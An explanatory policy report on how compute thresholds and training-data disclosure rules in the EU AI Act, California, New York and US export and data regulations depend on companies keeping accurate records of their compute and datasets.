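# Why AI rules are hard to enforce when companies do not know what data they hold or how much compute they use

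## What must be known before an AI rule can be enforced?

Many rules on artificial intelligence depend on how much computation went into training a model and what data it learned from. The amount of computation often determines whether a company has to follow a rule, while data rules usually require the company to describe its sources to the public or to an authority. In both cases, the authority starts with the company's own records, because the company or its suppliers have the chips, logs and datasets. If those records are missing or incomplete, the authority may be unable to establish whether anyone broke the rule, even if the rule is clear and the fine is large.

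### What compute and data measure

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of the arithmetic these adjustments require, and a model's training compute is the total number of such steps used to train it. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed.

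The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and be built into many products) poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Extra duties then fall on its provider, the company legally responsible for the model on the EU market. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip near 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, a single H100 would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which lies above it.

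Lawmakers would rather regulate what a model can do, or the harm it might cause, but they cannot observe either before the model exists, so they use compute as a stand-in. A company can estimate compute in advance, and only well-funded developers can afford a great deal of it, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities. Compute also tracks ability to some degree. In a comparison of 231 language models reproduced by Erben and colleagues, models with larger training runs predicted text with less error.

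The link is loose, though. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, further training worth about 2% of a small model's original compute raised its score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute thresholds as a useful first screen at the training stage but denies that they can govern what happens afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises a more general worry, that thresholds favour whatever can be measured, even where the risk itself cannot be. These objections are to relying on compute alone, and they still allow it to be used to pick out models that deserve a closer look, provided that somebody knows how much compute was used.

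Training data can reveal risks that are not apparent from the amount of compute used. MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, normally searches for compounds of low toxicity. When its users reversed that aim, it produced tens of thousands of highly toxic ones in less than six hours, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Specialised scientific models may need far less compute than a large chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, therefore set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23, a thousandth of that, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone applying such a rule needs to know how many operations were used to train the model and what the dataset contained. Lawmakers also ask about data for reasons unrelated to capability, above all copyright.

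A company needs two kinds of record to answer questions about its data. A data inventory lists what data the company holds, where it is, where it came from and what it is used for. Data lineage is the history of a piece of data, from its source through every copy and change to a finished product or model. An inventory might show that a company has an archive of web pages on its servers, but the company needs lineage to tell which of those pages were kept after filtering and which model was trained on them.

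### The steps of enforcement

Enforcement starts with a company deciding whether the rule applies to it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells providers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its estimate meets the threshold, and otherwise must keep tracking its total throughout the model's life. A company with no estimate can do neither and will most likely do nothing. The Commission then receives no notice, and it has no list of models that would show that one is missing. It may classify the model on its own authority, but it first needs some other reason to suspect that the provider should have notified it.

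According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, providers must document a model's architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption, and keep this documentation up to date. If the compute figure is missing, an engineer who knows the model's size and the amount of data it processed can still make a fair estimate. A missing record of where the data came from and how it was filtered is harder to restore, because a company that kept neither the original web pages nor its filter settings cannot reconstruct how it selected the data. Erben and colleagues suspect that companies' internal compute estimates often rest on less formal documentation than a regulator would need.

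The company's notification under the AI Act should then give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method, including any approximations. Without that explanation, someone reading the form could not tell a guess from a careful measurement. Weak records also make the public summaries of training content, which the Act requires, hard to check. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, found that most providers named Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without giving the version. Common Crawl is released in dated versions with different contents, so a reader of those summaries cannot look up which pages a provider used.

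The fourth step is checking, which also starts with information from the company. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the first formal requests for documents or answers to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, gained its powers. Such a request can reveal that two figures conflict, but it cannot produce a figure the company does not have. The authority also cannot measure compute itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all rely on self-reported compute and have no independent technical means of verifying it.

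The last step is correction or punishment. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To punish a breach of the extra duties, however, the Commission has to show that the duties applied, and from what date. Under the compute test, they begin when the model's running total of compute passes 10^25, so the Commission cannot date the breach if nobody kept that total. It may still have a narrower case about the missing documentation. Poor data records also hinder correction, because a company cannot remove material that it cannot find.

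### Four kinds of not knowing

A company may lack a figure for quite different reasons:

- **Nobody recorded it.** Engineers ran two jobs on the same chips and kept no note of how much each job used.
- **The record is scattered.** One team has the logs for pre-training, another has those for later training, and no one has ever added them up.
- **Another firm holds it.** A start-up adapts a model whose developer has never disclosed the original training compute.
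- **The quantity has no agreed definition.** Two auditors with the same complete logs reach different totals because they disagree about which computation belongs to the model.

It is unclear how often large developers fail to record their compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) states that companies do not necessarily track the exact amount. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts because compute is so expensive, though they say their knowledge of companies' inner workings comes mostly from limited public data and informal talks with employees. These views are compatible, because a firm can know exactly what it spent on chips without knowing how many operations went into one model. When several programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure each program's utilisation (the share of the chip's peak speed that it achieves), so the firm has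 no record of the division unless its engineers log it some other way.

When records are scattered, the facts exist and someone with enough time and access could assemble them, although the volume can be daunting. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues consider chip-by-chip logs so unwieldy at that scale that they would let companies submit averages.

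Better internal records do not help a company when another company holds the figure it needs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that a developer that sends queries to another company's closed model will often not know how much compute those queries used. A regulator can sometimes write a substitute figure into the rule. The European Commission treats a downstream modifier, a company that further trains someone else's model, as a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for one without.

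Even when records are perfect, people can disagree about what to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. One dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Casper and colleagues would count the compute that went into the teacher, and they read the Commission's draft guidelines as doing the same. The final guidelines leave it out. The same model, with the same logs, could therefore have very different totals under the draft and final guidelines. An authority can settle such a question for its own law by listing what counts, at least until developers adopt a technique that the list does not cover.

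### Ignorance and concealment

Concealment is a separate problem, in which the company has the figure but withholds it or supplies a false one. Erben and colleagues describe two ways a provider could do this: reporting less compute than it used, or not declaring a large training run at all. Casper and colleagues worry about manoeuvres that stay closer to the letter of the rules. For instance, if a law exempted freely available resources from the compute count, a developer could publish a half-finished model, resume work on it and leave out the compute used before publication.

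Outsiders cannot always tell whether a provider does not know what data it used or is hiding it. If a provider names Common Crawl without a version, the summary does not show whether the provider lost track of which version it used or would prefer that copyright holders not look up their own pages.

An authority still has reason to find out whether a company has the relevant records or never made them, because the remedies differ. An order to produce documents works only if the documents exist. If they don't, only an earlier duty to keep records would have helped. Protected channels for whistleblowers, which Erben and colleagues recommend, likewise depend on an employee who knows the figure. A harder case is a company that deliberately doesn't measure because the result might bring new duties, since a search of its files would find nothing.

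### Distance from the threshold

A missing or uncertain figure does not always matter. Erben and colleagues calculated the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B with a simple formula and a more detailed one, and got 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.06 × 10^25 operations. Both are far above the 10^25 threshold, so the choice of method has no legal effect. Errors can also be harmless well below the threshold. If a company counts 10^24 operations but has missed half of the total, the true figure is 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold.

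Small errors in a compute estimate can determine whether a model near the threshold of 10^25 operations is counted as over it. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 operations, an error within that margin could put the true total at 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves the same doubt about which side of the threshold the true total is on. The two usual methods of estimating compute can differ by a factor of two, and a margin that large would widen the uncertain range to between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25.

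Whether a lost record matters also depends on how much compute it covers. A late training step for the Tülu 405B model took roughly 5 × 10^20 operations out of a total of about 4 × 10^25, so losing the log of that step would not affect whether the model exceeded a threshold of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek used around 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the pre-training stage. If another company divided its compute in the same way but recorded only the 9 × 10^24 operations used for pre-training, its records would put the model below the threshold, while its true total would be about 1.1 × 10^25.

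Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference between two estimates for the same model as evidence of non-compliance, because honest differences in method are not normally that large. A company far above the threshold can report a total below it only by leaving out most of its computation.

Missing records matter more when a rule concerns data. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, however much compute the model used. Copyright holders want to know whether a particular work was in the dataset, and a company cannot answer that with an estimate when the record is missing.

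## Which rules depend on an amount of compute, and what must be reported?

In December 2026, a developer of large models faces thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, depending on where it builds or offers the model. The EU requires providers to document their training compute and, above 10^25 operations, to report it. California's threshold is 10^26, and New York's will be the same from January 2027. Neither state requires developers to report the figure, so developers work out for themselves whether they exceed the threshold, and no official sees the calculation. A US export rule in force since 19 November 2026 uses a different quantity, the speed of the chips that a data centre makes available to Chinese companies.

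### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its abilities and sets no compute threshold. The European Commission's guidelines add an indicative criterion, under which a model should normally count if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes roughly that much compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is still excluded because it does one narrow task, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be included. A missing compute record is therefore a limited problem for this classification, because the Commission can also look at what the model does.

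Article 53 requires providers to give their technical documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must state the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that does not know its energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used, but a company with neither electricity readings nor a compute record would have no basis for an estimate. Calculating the training time requires the start and end dates of each run, which the software that schedules jobs on the chips normally logs.

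Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this documentation duty if they meet certain conditions and the model does not pose systemic risk. An open-source developer that has used 5 × 10^24 operations may therefore have no duty to document its compute for the authorities. It still needs to keep a running total of its compute, because the exemption ends if the model comes to pose systemic risk.

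The provider's two weeks to notify the Commission start when it learns that a model will pass 10^25 operations. This is often before training has finished, since developers allocate their chips in advance. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model, so an update does not restart the count. Suppose a provider uses 7 × 10^24 operations before release and another 10^24 on each of four updates. The fourth update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, perhaps a year or more after the original team moved on. The provider therefore needs one record of the compute used by every team on every version. Companies that modify someone else's model apply the separate one-third test.

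A provider can accept that its model has crossed the threshold and still dispute the classification. It must show that the model's abilities do not match those of the most advanced models, or that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission advises providers to support such arguments with evidence such as benchmark results, the number of parameters, the number of training examples and the methods used to select data. This is considerably more documentation than the notification requires, which is only an estimate and an account of the method. The Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds 10^25. Safety measures are not a ground for exemption, and the extra duties continue while the Commission decides.

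These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but had not done so when it issued the guidelines in July 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that would mainly delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not change the threshold, the notification duty or the compute items in Annex XI.

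### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU's threshold but well under California's.

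The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, but some hardware can also do part of the work in integer arithmetic. A developer that used both would need two totals for the same model, one for the AI Act and one for rules that also count integer operations.

New York's law has nearly the same definition. Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, along with models distilled from them. The amendments removed the cost test and the provision on distillation. A company could have checked the cost test against invoices it already keeps,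 but suppliers' bills do not list the number of operations, which the remaining test requires.

California's legislators also made their bill depend more on the compute figure as they revised it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including excluding models below the compute threshold and removing independent audits that would have begun in 2030. New York dropped its own requirement for annual audits. A developer that wrongly puts its compute below 10^26 will therefore consider itself outside the law, and no auditor has a duty to check the figure.

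Both laws apply before training is complete. Mayer Brown (2025) describes SB 53 as covering developers that have trained a frontier model or started to train one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that the developer "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. A training plan can therefore determine whether a law applies at the start, and the developer needs logs of the compute it actually used to tell whether it kept to the plan.

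Each state also has a revenue test. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer can check this from its ordinary group accounts if it knows which companies count as affiliates.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. In New York, the report must give the developer's website, a means of contacting it, the release date, the languages and types of output supported, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. California's requirements are much the same. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and must publish a framework describing how they manage that risk. They also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every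 three months. New York does not require the transparency report to include training compute, training time or energy consumption. A developer needs to know its compute total to tell whether a report is due, but can publish a complete report without disclosing that total.

The two states differ more on incident reporting. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Both require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies report to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York.

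New York's new office could eventually require large developers to report their compute without new legislation. These developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it at least every two years. Under the Act, the statement must include names, addresses, owners and contacts, as well as "all the information required by the office". Cooley notes that the office also has broad power to make rules, including on further reporting, and that California's law gives its agency no similar power.

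The law is less clear about companies that build on other firms' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats companies that only use, host, license or build applications on these models as outside the law. Cooley, however, advises firms that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether it applies to them. The compute total includes the original training run, which suggests that even light fine-tuning of a model above 10^26 would produce another frontier model. But the law defines a developer by the compute that "the person has used", and a company that fine-tunes another firm's model did not carry out the original run. If that run still counts, the company would need the original developer's compute total; otherwise its own logs would be enough.

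New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller company that uses more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report but does not face these fines for failing to. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, but both states' laws remain valid unless Congress or a court acts.

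### Federal reporting on models and clusters

For a little over a year, the United States had a federal reporting duty broader than those of the states. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological sequence models. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of safety tests.

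The order also covered computing clusters, groups of machines in one data centre linked by fast networks. Its threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster of that size running continuously at peak speed would take less than twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. To do this, an owner needed only an inventory of its chips and network equipment, even if it had no record of which models those chips had trained.

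In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, that was under way or planned for the next six months. Clusters would have counted only if their network links were faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the executive order. A company would have needed a forecast of its training runs as well as records of past ones. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Bureau never finalized the rule.

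The Bureau's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule introduced controls on closed AI model weights, meaning model parameters that developers do not publish. The controls applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so exporters would have needed to know a model's compute total to tell whether they needed a licence. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

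Congress has not replaced the executive order. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would again set the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers above that threshold would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying a system, and supply information about its training and data on request. An official could ask for the compute records, but each developer would first have to recognise that its system was covered.

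### The chip rule of November 2026

American export controls long applied to chips shipped to China but not to chips that a Chinese company rented in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) made know-your-customer checks a condition of licences for certain chip exports to China and Macau, to prevent unauthorised remote access.

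The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre begins to supply such companies after it has received the chips, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must obtain a licence. The rule's text uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used AI.

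Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and 750 H100s reach the threshold. Running continuously at peak speed, they would need about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore covers customers who rent far too little capacity to train a model above the American thresholds in a reasonable time.

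To apply this test, the operator must know which chips it has, including American chips inside foreign-made equipment, according to Morrison Foerster. It must know how much of the chips' computing capacity it supplies to the companies in question, adding together data centres that are linked to share work. It must also trace who owns its customers, because the rule covers indirect access and requires "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. A cloud company's billing system probably records how much capacity each account rents, but the account may belong to a reseller that supplies someone else.

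Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, are exempt. An operator that relies on this exemption must know how many chips its customer uses and what the customer uses them for.

The rule does not require operators to report regularly how much compute they supply to Chinese companies. Each operator calculates the amount itself and applies to the Bureau if it needs a licence. Data centres that were already supplying significant amounts before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days of its effective date, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

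### The rules side by side

| Rule | Threshold | Who must act | What they must report, to whom and when | Status in December 2026 | Internal record needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP plus specified types of output (indicative) | Provider | Compute, training time and energy in technical documentation, to the AI Office or national authorities on request | In force since August 2025 | Compute total, dates of training runs, energy readings or estimate |
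| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Provider | Compute estimate and method, to the Commission within two weeks | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Forecast before pre-training, then a ledger across all versions |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Frontier developer | Public transparency report at release; large developers also send risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months; no compute figure | In force since January 2026 | Training plan, cumulative count including later training, group accounts |
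| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Frontier developer | Similar reports, to the Department of Financial Services, plus a disclosure statement from large developers at least every two years; no compute figure listed | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California, plus ownership records |
| US chip rule | More than 12 million TPP supplied to companies from China and other listed places | Chip exporter or data centre | Licence application to the Bureau of Industry and Security; existing services need a licence by 17 February 2027 | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chip inventory, capacity supplied to each customer, customers' ownership and uses |
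| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 operations | Developer | Information on training and data, to the Department of Energy on request | Bill, not law | Compute total, training and data records |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological sequence models; 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Developer or cluster owner | Training plans, security measures and test results; cluster location and capacity; to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 | Training plan and compute forecast; inventory of chips and networks |
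| Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule | 10^26 operations; 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Developer or cluster owner | Current activities and plans for the next six months, to the Bureau every quarter | Never made final | Schedule of future runs and chip purchases |
| AI Diffusion Rule, model weights | 10^26 operations | Exporter of closed model weights | Licence application to the Bureau before export | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 | Compute total for each exported model |

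## Which rules depend on what data a company holds, and what must be reported?

Few data rules start at a fixed amount of data. A developer usually has to describe its training data because it has released a certain kind of model, or because customers will use its system for something sensitive, such as sorting job applications. A company with poor records can therefore usually tell that a data rule applies to it, but may be unable to supply what the rule requires. Two regimes do set numbers. A US rule on transfers of personal data counts people or devices, and a Chinese security standard limits the share of unlawful content in training data. (The lower compute threshold for biological sequence models, now revoked, combined a type of data with an amount of compute.)

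### The EU's public summary of training content

Even open-source providers that are exempt from keeping technical documentation must publish the AI Act's summary of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the mandatory form, which covers all stages of training and all data, whether or not copyright protects it. Documents that a model looks up while answering a question fall outside the mandatory sections unless the model also learns from them.

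For each type of data, the provider ticks one of three size bands:

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video (each) | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

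A token is a word or part of a word. The upper limit of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the lower limit, so a company that believes it used 2 trillion tokens could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and still select the correct band.

The rest of the form requires more precise records for some sources than for others, partly to protect trade secrets. For data licensed from copyright holders, a provider only has to confirm that it has such licences and give the type of data. For public datasets, it must name and link to each one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type used in training. If it ran its own web crawler, it must list the top 10% of the domains it copied, by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

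The Commission counts Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a provider that downloads a Common Crawl archive must name the archive but does not have to list any domains. A provider that crawls the same websites itself must list thousands of them. Companies that collect their own data therefore need the most detailed records to complete the form. No provider has to reveal the exact mix of sources or list individual works.

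Providers must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market. If they train the model further on data that changes the summary, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The European Commission says that for models on the market before 2 August 2025, providers may leave gaps in the summary if they explain why they cannot reasonably obtain the information.

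### Filling in the EU form

Suppose a large company is about to release a text model trained on 6 trillion tokens. Public datasets supplied 4 trillion and the company's own crawler 1.5 trillion. The remaining 0.5 trillion came from licensed archives, users' chats and text written by other AI models. The compliance officer has to answer eight questions.

1. Which versions of the model does the summary cover? The officer needs a list of versions and the data used to train each one, because versions can share a summary only if its content would be identical.
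2. How much data did the company use? The form requires the size after filtering and before training, so the officer needs a token count for the final dataset. Here the answer is the middle band. The size of the raw files could be misleading, since filtering may have removed most of them.
3. When did the company last collect data? The crawler's logs and the delivery dates of purchased datasets would give the month.
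4. Which public datasets are large? The cut-off is 3% of 4 trillion, or 120 billion tokens. At most 33 datasets can exceed it, but finding them requires the filtered size of every public dataset. If engineers merged the datasets first and did not label which text came from where, the officer cannot calculate those sizes.
5. Which domains did the crawler copy? If the company used content from 900,000 domains, it must list 90,000. To rank them, the officer needs the amount of text from each domain. The form also requires the crawler's name, purpose, dates of operation and behaviour, such as whether it respected paywalls.
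6. What did other companies supply? The officer needs the contracts to separate licences granted by copyright holders from datasets bought elsewhere. The company must name the main purchased datasets if their use is publicly known and otherwise describe them in general terms.
7. Did the company use its customers' data or the output of AI models? Product teams should know which services supplied user data. For AI-written text, the officer needs a log of which models produced it, because the form requires the name of any general-purpose model that is on the market.
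8. How did the company respect copyright holders' opt-outs and remove illegal content? The officer needs the crawler and filter settings, and an account of the opt-out methods followed by whoever compiled the datasets the company obtained.

Questions 4 and 5 are the hardest to answer afterwards because they require quantities for each source. The officer can answer several of the others from contracts or by asking colleagues.

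A small website may not be among the 90,000 domains. The Commission recommends that providers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain. Answering is voluntary, and the company would need a searchable record of all 900,000 domains. The AI Office can check whether a provider completed the form correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the training data.

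### Data behind high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate data rules for high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who can get a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The amount of data makes no difference, so a small model trained on a few thousand job applications can be covered.

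Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires suitable practices for managing training, validation and testing data. These must cover how the company collected the data, where it came from, and how staff labelled and cleaned it. For personal data, the company must also know why it was originally collected. The company must examine the data for bias and identify any gaps that would prevent it from complying with the Act.

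The company must put much of this in its technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex 4* page requires, where relevant, datasheets that describe the datasets, where they came from, and how the company obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. This documentation is for national authorities and the bodies that assess products before sale, and the company does not have to publish it.

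Article 10 requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", but it sets no numerical standard for quality. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write technical standards for high-risk systems, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They published one, on quality management, that October, but the others were still unfinished.

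The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the rules. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, became law in July 2026. It moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

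A company that is collecting data now for a system it will release in 2028 still needs to record where the data comes from. If it relies on another firm's model or tools, the two must agree in writing on what information the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source tools do not need such an agreement unless they supply a general-purpose model. Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form.

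### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, California's law on training data transparency, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI systems available to Californians, whether free or paid, if the system was released or substantially modified on or after 1 January 2022. It has no compute or revenue threshold. It exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. For the others, developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their website, covering:

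- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a general range, with estimates for datasets that keep changing
- the types of data points, meaning the kinds of label used or, for unlabelled data, its general characteristics
- whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
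- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers
- whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified them, and why
- when the data was collected, and whether collection is continuing
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

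Some of these answers need almost no records. A developer that has copied millions of web pages can safely say that its data includes copyrighted material, but it would need evidence about every item to say that everything is in the public domain. The date of first use is harder to determine, because a dataset may have been in storage for years before anyone trained a model on it. The law does not specify the unit for counting data points, so one developer could count web pages and another tokens.

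*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptions of data from access to the data itself. AB 2013 requires only descriptions. A novelist who wants to know whether a particular book was used needs a yes-or-no answer about one document, which the paper calls membership access. A developer would need a searchable index of its training data to give that answer reliably, but not to write the descriptions AB 2013 requires. The paper also lists information for which it cites no existing legal requirement, including the names of data vendors and how much the people who labelled the data were paid.

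### Records of personal data under the GDPR

Article 30 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is older and broader than the AI rules. Since May 2018 it has required organisations to keep a written record of how they process personal data. An organisation that decides why and how to use the data must record:

- its name and contact details
- the purposes of the processing
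- the categories of people and personal data involved
- the categories of recipients
- any transfers outside the EU
- where possible, when it will delete the data and how it protects it

A firm that processes data on another's behalf keeps a shorter record. Both must show their records to the data protection authority on request, but neither has to publish them.

The original text exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees unless their processing is more than occasional, is likely to put people's rights at risk, or involves sensitive data such as health records. An AI company that regularly trains on personal data would find it hard to claim its processing is occasional. In May 2025 the Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and requiring records only for processing likely to pose a high risk.

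A record can satisfy Article 30 and still be of little use for tracing training data. For example, a company might record that it processes "contact details of website users" for "developing language models". To find the dataset and the models trained on it, the company would also need a data inventory and data lineage.

The Digital Omnibus requires a more detailed processing record when a company uses sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in an AI system, which is now allowed under strict conditions. The record must explain why using this data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

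### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, restricts deals that could give certain foreign governments, companies or people access to Americans' personal data. It is not an AI law. *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Department of Justice, 2025) set an effective date of 8 April 2025. The department's fact sheet, *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*, lists the "countries of concern" as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also covers foreign companies that are based in one of these countries or at least 50% owned by one.

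Data counts as "bulk" above these amounts:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 US persons |
| Three other kinds of biological data, including data on proteins | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location data | More than 1,000 US devices |
| Health data or financial data | More than 10,000 US persons |
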